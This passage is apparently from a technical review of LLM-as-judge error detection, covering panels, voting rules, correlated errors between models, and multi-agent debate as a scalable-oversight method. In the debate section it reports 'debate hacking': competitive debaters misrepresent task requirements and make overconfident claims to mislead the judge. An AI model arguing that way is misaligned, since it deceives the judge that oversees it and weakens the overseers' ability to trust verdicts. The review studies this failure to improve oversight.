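| GPT-4-0613 | 6.8% | 25.8% | 11.5% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4-0125 | 11.9% | 54.8% | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 38.6% | 32.6% | 26.4% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 39.2% | 32.2% | 31.6% | 9.8% |

Both versions of GPT-4 caught a much smaller share of GPT-4's errors than of Llama 2's. The other two judges caught a larger share of GPT-4's errors, so those errors were probably not just harder to find. Claude 3 Opus is the most useful comparison because its Chatbot Arena rating was almost the same as GPT-4-0125's. This is not a controlled test, since the two sets contain different errors, but it suggests that a model is a poor choice to judge responses from its own family.

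To improve detection, Tan and colleagues trained a second classifier on the internal states of another model as it read the answer, then combined the two classifiers' scores. On one set of answers by Qwen 2.5 7B in which all the errors were self-consistent, the original classifier alone had an ROC area of 0.825. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised this to 0.879, and adding Qwen 2.5 72B raised it to 0.869. With 3-billion-parameter models, it reached 0.845 for Llama and 0.836 for Qwen. In this test, the second model's size mattered more than whether it came from a different family.

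## Does combining separate verdicts help?

A second model improved detection in Tan and colleagues' test, but their method uses both models' internal states. A developer who accesses models through a company's interface usually sees only their verdicts. The simplest way to combine several models in that case is to have each one judge the response separately and apply a fixed rule to the verdicts. Researchers call such a group of models a panel or a jury.

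The gain from combining verdicts depends on the rule used to combine them and on how often the judges make the same mistakes. In published tests, language models share so many mistakes that a panel seldom beats its best member.

### Rules for combining verdicts

Most rules for combining verdicts flag a response when a minimum number of judges flag it. A majority vote requires more than half the judges, while the any-flag rule requires only one. A minority veto sets the minimum between these, for example at 4 of 14 judges. Lowering the minimum can only add flagged responses, so recall and the false-alarm rate both rise or stay the same. The any-flag rule therefore catches at least as many errors as the judge with the highest recall, and raises at least as many false alarms as the judge with the most.

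The case for majority voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. For the theorem to apply to error detection, each judge must be more likely to be right than wrong on both erroneous and correct responses, which means a recall above 50% and a false-alarm rate below 50%. A large panel of independent judges with 25% recall would miss nearly every error under a majority vote, even if no judge raised a false alarm.

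A weighted rule accounts for differences between judges. Suppose a judge has recall r and false-alarm rate f on labelled examples. By Bayes' rule, a flag from this judge multiplies the odds that the response contains an error by r/f, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − f). If the judges err independently, the panel starts from the base-rate odds, multiplies them by one such factor per judge, and flags the response if the resulting probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

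A simple vote counts every model's flag equally, even when one flag is much stronger evidence of an error than another. In ReaLMistake's fact verification task, 62.9% of all responses contained errors, compared with 95% of those GPT-4-0125 flagged. A flag from GPT-4-0125 would therefore multiply the odds of an error by about 11, while a flag from Llama 2 70B would leave them almost unchanged.

### Three independent judges

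Take three judges, each with 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, at a base rate of 62%. If their mistakes are independent, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 60.0% | 10.0% | 90.7% | 64.4% |
| Majority (two flags) | 64.8% | 2.8% | 97.4% | 69.5% |
| Any-flag (one flag) | 93.6% | 27.1% | 84.9% | 91.7% |
| Unanimity (three flags) | 21.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25.6% |

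The any-flag rule misses an error only if all three judges miss it, which happens 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. It passes a correct response only if all three judges accept it, which happens 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time. The majority vote mainly removes false alarms, which raises F2 only slightly.

The any-flag rule owes part of its high F2 to the base rate, since flagging every response would already score 89.1%. If only 5% of responses contained an error, the majority vote would have the highest F2, at 62.5%, while the any-flag rule and a single judge would both score about 46%. The probability that a response contains an error, given the number of flags, explains the reversal:

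| Flags out of three | Base rate 62% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 65.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 91.9% |

If errors are common, a response with one flag and two passes is more likely wrong than right. If errors are rare, the flag hardly changes the odds, and about 94% of such responses are correct. A rule for combining verdicts that was chosen on ReaLMistake, where most responses contain an error, may therefore be a poor choice for everyday use.

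### When the judges make the same mistakes

If all three judges give the same verdict on every response, no rule for combining their verdicts does better than one judge. Recall stays at 60%, the false-alarm rate at 10% and F2 at 64.4%, while the cost triples. Agreement also becomes misleading. At a base rate of 5%, three flags mean a 92% chance of an error if the judges are independent, but only 24%, the same as one flag, if their verdicts always match.

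Real panels fall between these extremes. In a simple model of partial dependence, the three judges give the same verdict on a random share of responses and judge independently on the rest. Among erroneous responses, and separately among correct ones, that share equals the correlation between any two judges' mistakes (0 if the mistakes are independent, 1 if they always coincide).

| Correlation | Majority: recall / false alarms / F2 | Any-flag: recall / false alarms / F2 |
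|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.8% / 2.8% / 69.5% | 93.6% / 27.1% / 91.7% |
| 0.4 | 62.9% / 5.7% / 67.4% | 80.2% / 20.3% / 81.4% |
| 1 | 60.0% / 10.0% / 64.4% | 60.0% / 10.0% / 64.4% |

The best rule depends on which judges share errors, not just on the average correlation. If two of the judges are copies of each other and the third is independent, the copies decide every majority vote and the third judge has no effect. Under the any-flag rule, the third judge would raise recall from 60% to 84% and false alarms from 10% to 19%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, likewise report that the better voting method depends on whether mistakes are shared by most judges or concentrated in a smaller group.

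### How much do models' mistakes overlap?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of shared errors, using multiple-choice questions. It covers 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would agree a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models agreed 42.3% of the time, against 12.7% for random picks.

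Choosing models from different companies reduces the overlap in errors only a little. On the second leaderboard, with other factors held constant, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than others, and models with the same architecture 7.6 points more often. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even across companies and architectures, so the models a developer would most want on a panel are among the least independent.

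These figures do not apply directly to yes/no verdicts, because two judges that are both wrong about a yes/no question necessarily agree. A panel's usefulness depends on how often its judges are wrong about the same responses. Shared wrong beliefs can still lead several judges to mark the same false statement as correct.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether different models make mistakes on the same items. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. On 1,000 items from MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, the average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.391.

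A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose mistakes have an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with a correlation φ of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/φ, here about 2.6, so adding more judges of the same kind would never make the panel equivalent to three independent judges. Five of the nine judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average. Hossain and colleagues found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges in their study.

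Kohli also simulated nine judges with the same error rates but independent mistakes. On MNLI, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel. When all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

Some of this overlap could come from the items. People disagreed strongly about a third of the sentences, and judges that all chose the second most popular reading were counted as making the same mistake. To account for this, Kohli simulated items with low, medium and high human disagreement separately, but this explained only 6.8% of the gap. Dividing the items into ten narrower bands of disagreement explained 13.5%.

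Repeated votes from one model are even less independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 models on LLMBar, a benchmark of paired responses. In the same paper, the smallest of these models had an accuracy of 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five. This fits the weak results of self-consistency on ReaLMistake, where the extra votes also came from the same model.

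### A vote that lowered recall

Kamoi and colleagues tested majority voting on ReaLMistake. Llama 2 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen 1.5 72B each judged every response with four prompts, and the panel's verdict was the most common of the twelve. The table shows recall and F1 on GPT-4's responses, with each member's scores averaged over its four prompts.

| Task | Llama 2 70B: recall / F1 | Mixtral 8x7B: recall / F1 | Qwen 1.5 72B: recall / F1 | Vote: recall / F1 |
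|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem generation | 75.3% / 59.5% | 35.1% / 45.5% | 23.3% / 32.8% | 25.3% / 37.9% |
| Fact verification | 83.2% / 69.9% | 44.3% / 46.8% | 17.0% / 24.9% | 28.4% / 39.1% |
| Answerability | 79.3% / 69.8% | 29.6% / 38.3% | 8.9% / 15.1% | 17.2% / 26.8% |

The vote had a lower F1 than the best member on all three tasks and on all three sets of Llama 2's responses. In all six cases, it was also below the three members' average F1. The worst result was on Llama 2's answerability responses, where the vote caught 0.8% of the errors.

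Condorcet's condition explains most of this. Mixtral and Qwen missed more than half of GPT-4's errors on every task, so they usually outvoted Llama when it flagged one. Llama cast only four of the twelve votes, so it could not produce a majority alone.

The vote scored a lower F1 than Llama, which means little by itself because Llama's flags on two of the tasks were little better than chance. But combining the models' weak signals on these tasks produced flags that were no better than chance. On fact verification, the vote's published precision and recall correspond to 25 correct flags out of 40 (62.5%), while 62.9% of all responses contained an error. On answerability, they correspond to 15 out of 25 (60.0%), against a base rate of 62.1%.

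The experiment provides little evidence about panels of good judges, since all three members were open models released in 2023 or early 2024. Kamoi and colleagues did not report results for the any-flag rule. On fact verification, its false-alarm rate would have been at least 84%, which was Llama's own rate.

### A veto for lenient judges

If most judges tend to accept what they read, a few dissenters may be right when the majority is wrong. Jain and colleagues tested this on feedback about pupils' Python programs, with fourteen models as judges. Under a majority vote, the panel caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to reject a piece of feedback, it caught 30.9% and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback.

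The gain is small. The veto would catch about 140 (31%) of the 453 invalid items and wrongly reject about 248 (4.5%) of the 5,520 valid ones. Under the same rule, fourteen independent judges, each with 25% recall and a 4% false-alarm rate, would have caught 48% of the invalid items and wrongly rejected only 0.2% of the valid ones.

Lowering the threshold to a single rejection could catch at most 74% of the invalid items, because none of the fourteen judges rejected the other 26% (a figure caption in the same paper gives about 29%). If the judges had been independent with 25% recall, all fourteen would have missed only 1.8%. The judges unanimously accepted only about 58% of the valid items, so this threshold could also reject as many as 2,300 valid items to catch about 335 invalid ones.

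Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. They compared each rule's estimates with human labels for six models and reported the largest error, which was 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge and 14.8 for the majority vote. An item needed eight votes to pass, so missing verdicts counted against it and caused much of the majority vote's error. After they repaired most of the missing verdicts, the largest error fell to 4.8 points for the majority vote and 2.8 for the veto.

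An estimate of the overall share of valid feedback can be close even when many individual verdicts are wrong. The veto missed about 313 invalid items, more than two thirds of them, and wrongly rejected about 248 valid ones. These mistakes nearly cancel out, so the estimated share would be off by only about one point. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

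Their second method uses the labels to estimate each judge's error rates and correct for them. Let e be the share of a model's feedback that is invalid, and let r and f be a judge's recall and false-alarm rate. The judge should then pass this share of the feedback:

(1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − r).

Fourteen models and fourteen judges give 196 observed shares, from which the method estimates 42 unknowns, fourteen each for e, r and f. It fits these values to the observed shares while keeping them close to the rates known from human labels. It penalizes departures from the judges' known recall most heavily, because low recall is the main source of bias.

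Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's feedback made the method about as accurate as the best vote, and labels for five reduced the error to 1.2 points. Using five of the six labelled sets for calibration left only one for testing, so the 1.2 is an average over six tests, each on one set. The 2.8 for the veto is the worst of six results, so the comparison somewhat favors the correction.

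The method also assumes that a judge is equally good at finding every model's errors. On ReaLMistake, however, GPT-4-0125 caught a much smaller share of GPT-4's errors than of Llama 2's. The correction adjusts only a model's overall score, so a developer cannot use it to decide which responses to reject.

### Juries against their best member

Whether a panel appears to help often depends on whether it is compared with its average member or its best one. Kohli's nine judges had an average accuracy of 67.5% on MNLI, and their majority vote reached 72.0%, a gain of 4.5 points. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8% alone, so the panel beat it by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

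An influential 2024 study by Verga and colleagues reported that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli points out that the study compared panels with the average individual judge, which helps to reconcile its finding with the results above. A developer who has no labelled examples cannot tell which judge is best, and may reasonably prefer a panel because it protects against picking a bad one. If labelled examples are available, it is fairer to compare the panel with its best member.

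Weighting the votes helped Kohli's panel only slightly. Kohli tried accuracy-weighted voting and the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates the judges' error rates and the true labels together from the pattern of votes. Even with access to the correct labels, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one, or about 2.4 points on MNLI. Weighting can reduce a poor judge's influence, but it can't produce a correct verdict when all the good judges are wrong. Methods that model the correlations directly may do better. Kohli cites one, CARE, that reduced aggregation error by up to 25%.

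*SLMJury* (2026) is closer to error detection, because its judges gave a yes/no verdict on whether an answer was correct. Its best single judge, Phi-4, was 89.55% accurate. The ten possible juries of three from the top five judges scored between 88.82% and 89.61%. The paper calls Phi-4 more accurate than any ensemble it tested, although by its own figures one jury was 0.06 points ahead. Three times the computation therefore improved accuracy by 0.06 points at most. Combining models can also fail to help when they answer questions instead of judging answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was 84.3% accurate, while the best model alone reached 90.5%.

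Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a differently built judge makes different mistakes. They had three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and a model called Jev judge responses against written criteria on nine datasets. Jev is a classifier-like model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation.

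The researchers collected Jev's twelve most confident errors on each of the seven datasets with graded criteria. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the mistakes were independent, the expected share would have been 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that answer in other cases with the same criterion and label. For Decider, a second classifier-like model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

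Some of these shared errors may come from the labels. On the datasets with several human raters, the raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so the judges may have agreed on a defensible reading. HealthBench, a set of chatbot replies to health questions with yes/no criteria, is a cleaner test because the physicians who labelled it were unanimous on 11 of the 12 errors selected there. The language models still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, when about 10 would be expected by chance.

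Rao and Callison-Burch found that a jury that took the middle rating of the three language models, or their majority verdict on yes/no criteria, never beat the most accurate individual judge. The jury scored zero to 12.8 points lower, and was significantly worse on three of the nine datasets. Adding Jev as a fourth member brought no significant gain, nor did more reasoning effort or more expensive models. They chose the best judge on the same cases they used for the comparison, which favours that judge. This could explain a small deficit, but hardly one of 12.8 points. It also does not explain why the jury returned Jev's wrong answer in 82 of the 84 confident errors.

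### When should a panel help?

A majority vote is worth trying when each judge catches more than half of the errors, the judges have similar accuracy, and their false alarms fall on different responses. It then mainly reduces false alarms. If the judges miss most errors, as the strongest ones did on two of ReaLMistake's tasks in 2024, a majority vote tends to miss even more. The any-flag rule or a low veto works better for such judges if they rarely raise false alarms and someone can check the additional flags. If one judge is clearly better than the rest, using it alone is usually cheaper and at least as accurate.

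Developers have to measure how much two judges' mistakes overlap, because judges from different companies or with different designs can still make the same mistakes. Suppose that two judges each miss 40 of 100 labelled errors. If their misses are independent, the second judge should catch about 24 of the 40 that the first one missed, and the any-flag rule would raise recall from 60% to about 84%. If the second judge catches only 5 of them, recall rises to 65%. Dividing the number of new false alarms the second judge raises on correct responses by the number of additional errors it catches gives the false alarms added per error caught.

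The developer can use the same labelled examples to choose between the rules. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting method on a small trusted set before applying it to new data. If the examples don't have a realistic base rate, the developer should reweight them so that they do.

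## Does debate between models beat a single judge?

Judges on a panel vote without seeing each other's reasons. If one of three judges detects a broken requirement that the other two miss, it is outvoted. In a debate, the models exchange arguments, so the judge that found the error can point it out to the others. But a persuasive argument can also lead a model to abandon a correct verdict.

Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of debate on ReaLMistake. In the November 2026 version of their paper, the best kind raised average F2 by about 1.4 points over the stronger of the two debating models, but lowered the score for some pairs. Competitive debate usually did far worse than one model judging alone.

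### Three ways to run a debate

In competitive debate, one model argues that the response contains an error, the other argues that it does not, and each tries to convince a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems. Chen and colleagues adapted their version from a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, and also tested a variant by Liang and colleagues, called MP, that gives the debaters personas.

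In consensus-seeking debate, each model reads the other's answer and revises its own towards agreement. This version follows a 2023 method by Du and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues designed the third kind, collaborative debate, and call it ColMAD. Its published algorithm has four steps:

1. Each model judges the response alone, using the ordinary single-judge prompt.
2. If the two verdicts match, that verdict is final and no debate takes place.
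3. If they differ, each model defends its own verdict over a fixed number of rounds, looking for points that the other has missed.
4. A judge reads the transcript, weighs the evidence and picks one of the two verdicts.

The debaters still take opposite sides, but the prompt describes their task as "collaborative truth-seeking with adversarial robustness". In each turn, a debater lists two to four checks that would settle the question and applies them to both positions. It then states the opponent's strongest correct point, names one way its own argument could fail, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The judge sees this argument but not the private reasoning the debater writes first.

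Debaters also have to quote the task's requirements. Software marks a quotation as verified only if its exact words appear in the input. This stops debaters from inventing requirements, but they can still misapply real ones. In the Marla example, a debater could quote the rule about rounding and have the quotation marked as verified, while wrongly claiming that the solution rounds something.

In the main tests, the judge is the same model as the first debater. Chen and colleagues count seven model calls per debate, which fits two initial verdicts, two rounds of two arguments, and one judgment.

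### How much could a perfect judge gain?

A response either contains an error or does not, so when two models disagree about whether it does, exactly one is right. A perfect judge would always side with that model. The only remaining mistakes would be on responses that both models got wrong, which the second step of the algorithm excludes from debate.

Chen and colleagues call this ideal the oracle collaboration. If the better model makes m mistakes and both models are wrong on c of the same responses, the oracle removes a fraction 1 − c/m of the better model's mistakes. This fraction ranged from 18% to 77% across their model pairs and tasks. They take this as evidence that different models hold complementary information, and report larger reductions in mistakes when the paired models come from different companies.

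That reading is too generous, because the oracle score would improve even if the partner guessed at random. A random guess is right on about half of the better model's mistakes, so a perfect judge would remove about 50% of them.

A partner that flags everything can do nearly as well. On ReaLMistake's mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 alone missed 13 errors and raised 15 false alarms, for a total of 28 mistakes. If its partner flagged every response, the oracle would correct all 13 misses and reduce the mistakes by 46%. The published range therefore reflects differences in how readily models flag a response as well as in what they know. It is an upper limit on what a judge could achieve, because a real judge has to work out from the arguments which model is right.

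### Results for collaborative debate

The table gives the average F2 of collaborative debate on GPT-4's responses and its difference from the F2 of the stronger model in each pair working alone. These scores come from one run at temperature 0. The last column gives the difference over ten runs at temperature 1, which Chen and colleagues ran only for the four pairs without DeepSeek-R1.

| First debater and judge | Second debater | Average F2 | Change, one run | Change, ten runs |
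|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 86.3% | +4.1 | +2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini | 86.2% | +4.0 | +2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mistral-Small-2603 | 79.2% | −3.0 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral-Small-2603 | 82.2% | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 82.1% | −0.15 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | +3.0 | – |

The average change is about +1.4 points in both columns. The first two rows use the same two models with the judge role swapped, so they are not independent evidence. For GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the gain persisted over ten runs but was more than a third smaller.

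A developer would compare the debate with the best model available, which is not always one of the two debaters. Over ten runs, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral-Small-2603 together scored about 79.8%, which is 2.5 points above Llama's 77.3% but below the 81.0% that GPT-4o-mini averaged alone.

An earlier version of the paper shows where the gain for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B came from. Over ten runs, the models and their debate had these average scores:

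| Task | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Collaborative debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem generation | 88.8% | 87.1% | 89.5% |
| Fact verification | 78.7% | 82.3% | 85.4% |
| Answerability | 75.1% | 62.5% | 75.2% |
| Average | 80.9% | 77.3% | 83.4% |

Debate clearly beat both models only on fact verification. A developer who used Llama for fact verification and GPT-4o-mini for the other two tasks would average 82.1%. This would achieve nearly half of debate's improvement over GPT-4o-mini, with one call per response instead of up to seven.

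The answerability scores also show how misleading a single run can be. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, collaborative debate scored 83.3% on this task at temperature 0 but averaged 75.2% over the ten runs. The ten-run averages account for randomness in the models' output, but every run uses the same 420 responses, so a different sample of errors could shift the result further.

The choice of partner also matters. The earlier version used Mistral 7B, which the November version replaced with Mistral-Small-2603. Collaborative debate with Mistral 7B scored 3.9 points above GPT-4o-mini and 1.8 above Llama. With Mistral-Small-2603, it scored 3.0 points below GPT-4o-mini and 0.5 above Llama.

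On Llama 2 70B's responses, the earlier version reports average scores of 93.7% and 94.3% for debates between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 90.3% for Llama 3.1 70B alone. The gain again comes from one task, answerability, where the score rose from 81.1% to 88.6% or 90.4%, depending on the judge. On the other two tasks, the debates scored slightly below the best single model.

The paper's claims have become more careful. In the ICML 2026 abstract, Chen and colleagues wrote that collaborative debate beat earlier protocols by up to 10 percentage points. In the November abstract, they dropped that figure and wrote that the advantage is consistent over several runs and pairs of different models.

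### Why did competitive debate do so badly?

The lowest average F2 in the published tables is 24.9%, for competitive debate between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o-mini as judge. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.2%, which is 57.3 points higher. The summary figure in the November version shows smaller losses, of 14 to 45 points on four of the six pairs. MP, the variant with personas, lost 24 and 40 points on the two pairs that include DeepSeek-R1.

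Chen and colleagues attribute these losses to what they call debate hacking. They scored the debaters' behaviour in the transcripts against a rubric. Competitive debaters often misrepresented the task's requirements or made overconfident claims, such as calling a response "fundamentally flawed". Consensus-seeking debaters more often repeated each other's arguments without checking them. Collaborative debate reduced all three behaviours.

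There may also be a simpler cause. F1 and F2 together determine how many errors a detector caught, so these counts can be calculated from the earlier version's scores on the mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini alone caught 85 of the 87 errors and DeepSeek-R1 caught 74, so both models must have flagged at least 72 of the same errors. After competitive debate, the judge flagged only 30, so it accepted as correct at least 42 errors that both models had found on their own.

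This could hardly have happened if matching verdicts had been final, as they are in the collaborative algorithm. The competitive protocol seems to have assigned opposite sides even when the models agreed, so one had to argue for a verdict it had rejected. Some of the advantage of collaborative debate may therefore come from accepting verdicts the models already agree on, rather than from better arguments.

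A test with two copies of GPT-4o-mini suggests that the prompts matter too. Collaborative debate scored about 20 points above competitive debate, whether the judge was GPT-4o-mini or Mistral 7B. When Chen and colleagues replaced the GPT-4o-mini judge with Mistral 7B, the average F2 of collaborative debate fell from 80.9% to 74.4%. A drop that large implies that many responses went to debate, even though two copies at temperature 0 should almost always agree and rarely need a judge. Collaborative debate did not beat GPT-4o-mini alone, which scored 82.2%, so the model gained nothing from debating itself.

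The results for consensus-seeking debate changed between versions. In the earlier version, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 75.4% after seeking consensus, well below either model alone. In the November version, the same pair scores higher than either model alone. Chen and colleagues now call consensus-seeking debate a strong baseline when the two models have similar F2 scores. It stops helping when one model is much better, and they suggest that the stronger model then gives up correct verdicts to reach agreement. Averaged over all six pairs, it still scored below the stronger single model.

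### Voting and equal budgets

The way to combine two models with the least compute is to accept their shared verdict when they agree and pick one of their verdicts at random when they don't. Chen and colleagues call this voting. Collaborative debate follows the same rule when the models agree, so comparing the two methods shows how much the arguments and the judge improve on a random choice when they disagree. In the earlier version's ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, voting averaged 79.4% and collaborative debate 83.4%.

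The judge therefore resolves disagreements better than chance, at least as measured by F2. But F2 favours recall, so a coin flip is a weak baseline. Part of the four-point difference could come from the judge siding more often with whichever debater says there is an error.

Debate also uses more computation than a single verdict. For this pair, a full collaborative debate used about 13,300 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and competitive debate used about 11,400. Consensus-seeking debate used 6,600 to 9,500, depending on the task. Collaborative debate should use fewer tokens per response on average if the models skip the exchange when they already agree.

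Chen and colleagues tested whether the extra computation explains the gain by comparing the debate with self-consistency on a similar budget of 14 verdicts per response. With self-consistency, GPT-4o-mini reached 82.0% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 77.4%. Collaborative debate scored 86.3%, so the budget alone cannot explain the gain.

The debate's lead over GPT-4o-mini is probably smaller than 4.3 points, though. The debate scored 86.3% in the single run at temperature 0 but averaged about 83.6% over ten runs, which would reduce the lead to 1.6 points.

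### Changing the prompt, the judge and the number of rounds

Chen and colleagues removed three parts of the collaborative prompt one after another, with Llama 3.1 70B as judge and GPT-4o-mini as the other debater:

| Prompt | Problem generation | Fact verification | Answerability | Average F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 90.1% | 89.0% | 79.7% | 86.3% |
| Without checked quotations | 89.7% | 88.3% | 80.5% | 86.2% |
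| Also without confidence | 89.2% | 86.7% | 82.1% | 86.0% |
| Also without self-audit | 89.9% | 84.1% | 82.8% | 85.6% |

They conclude that each part contributes to performance. The averages fall at each step, but the total drop of 0.7 points is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 1.1 points for this pair.

Without the three parts, F2 fell by 4.9 points on fact verification but rose by 3.1 on answerability. This may be because the input for fact verification includes the evidence, so a debater can support its case with a quotation. On answerability, the input usually doesn't contain the disputed facts, such as whether the Grieg crater is on Mars, so quoting the question cannot establish them. With only one run per prompt, chance could also explain part of the pattern.

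The stripped-down prompt still includes the general instruction to collaborate, and its score is close to that of the full version. That instruction and the rule for matching verdicts therefore seem to matter more than the formal parts of the full prompt.

Chen and colleagues also describe collaborative debate as robust to the choice of judge. Swapping the roles of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B changed its average F2 by 0.03 points, compared with 22.88 points for competitive debate. Both figures come from an earlier version of the paper and don't match the main table in the November version, but collaborative debate still scores almost the same there with either role assignment.

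This swap is a mild test because the two models are about equally good and both are debaters. The test with Mistral 7B was harder, and the weaker judge lowered collaborative debate's score by 6.6 points. That result is more relevant to scalable oversight, where the judge may be weaker than the debaters.

Additional rounds made little difference to collaborative debate but lowered the scores of competitive debate. Chen and colleagues suggest that competitive messages become less informative as the exchange goes on. More rounds may also give a debater more chances to mislead the judge.

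### Does debate produce better explanations?

A debate leaves a transcript that a person could use to find the fault. Chen and colleagues measured how often the transcripts named the errors that annotators had noted in GPT-4's mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1 as debaters:

| Kind of error | DeepSeek-R1 alone | Competitive debate | Collaborative debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong types of number | 38.2% | 38.2% | 44.1% |
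| Required phrase | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Ambiguous or unanswerable problem | 40.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Missing required content | 14.3% | 0.0% | 28.6% |
| Calculation error | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

Collaborative debate identified 29 of the 65 errors and competitive debate 23, compared with 26 for DeepSeek-R1 alone and 16 for Llama 3.1 70B alone. These are the smallest counts that fit the percentages. On these counts, a developer who uses Llama alone would identify 10 more errors by switching to DeepSeek-R1, or 13 more by having the two models debate collaboratively.

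Even after collaborative debate, the pair of models failed to name more than half of the annotated errors. Its F2 on this task was 90.1%, so it must have based many of its correct verdicts on something other than the error the annotator found.

### What does the theory prove?

Chen and colleagues support their design with a model from game theory. A judge reads the two models' initial answers and reasoning, X₀, and estimates the probability that the response contains an error. The debaters' messages, M, then shift the judge's log-odds of an error. R(X₀) is the lowest error rate any judge could achieve from X₀ alone, and R(X₀, M) is the lowest any judge could achieve from both X₀ and M.

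In the competitive game, each debater's reward is the probability that the judge adopts its side, whether or not that side is correct. If a debater can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk, it has no reason to argue differently when it is right than when it is wrong. The result can be a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information about the truth and neither debater can do better by changing its own strategy. An ideal judge then ignores the debate, and its error rate stays at R(X₀).

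In the consensus-seeking game, the reward is agreement, and the model treats the process as a filter that removes disagreements from the transcript. In the collaborative game, the reward is the amount of information that a message adds about the truth. With V for the error rate assigned to each protocol, Chen and colleagues derive the order

V(collaborative) ≤ V(consensus) ≤ R(X₀) = V(competitive).

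Part of this order follows from the definitions. Competitive debate is scored by its error rate at the equilibrium worst for the judge, while the other two protocols are scored at the equilibrium best for the judge. If competitive debate were also scored at its best equilibrium, it could be informative too, and the proof would no longer rank it last. The November version states that the result for competitive debate is a worst-case one and is compatible with studies in which such debate helped.

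The cheap-talk assumption is also doubtful when software checks quotations. A quotation passes the check only if its words are in the input, so what a debater can say depends on the facts.

The theory of collaborative debate assumes that the debaters try to inform the judge. Real models have no built-in reward for doing so, so the prompt has to get them to do it, and an instruction to seek the truth does not guarantee that they will.

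The proof comparing collaborative and consensus-seeking debate has another gap. It correctly shows that removing the disagreements from a given transcript cannot help an ideal judge, who could have ignored them. But the two protocols use different prompts and produce different transcripts, and the proof does not show that the collaborative transcript is more informative.

One step is wrong as stated. Chen and colleagues claim that collaborative debate has a strictly lower error rate whenever its messages add information. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 90% chance of an error. It flags the response and is wrong 10% of the time. A message then raises this probability to 95% in two thirds of such cases and lowers it to 80% in the rest. The message is informative, but the judge still flags every response, and its error rate is

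⅔ × 5% + ⅓ × 20% = 10%.

The error rate has not improved, because a message can lower it only if it sometimes changes the verdict. If the message instead moved the probability to either 95% or 40%, the judge would pass the 40% cases, and its error rate would fall to about 8.2%. The November version includes the condition that messages sometimes change the verdict in its result on consensus-seeking debate, which the first version's theory did not cover, but not in its result on collaborative debate. Adding the condition there would repair the claim.

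A larger problem is that the theory does not predict the most striking experimental result, that competitive debate often did far worse than the initial answers. Under the theory, it should never do worse, because an ideal judge can always ignore a useless debate. Chen and colleagues explain that real judges are not ideal and that misleading arguments can sway them. This is plausible, but the theory leaves out this weakness.

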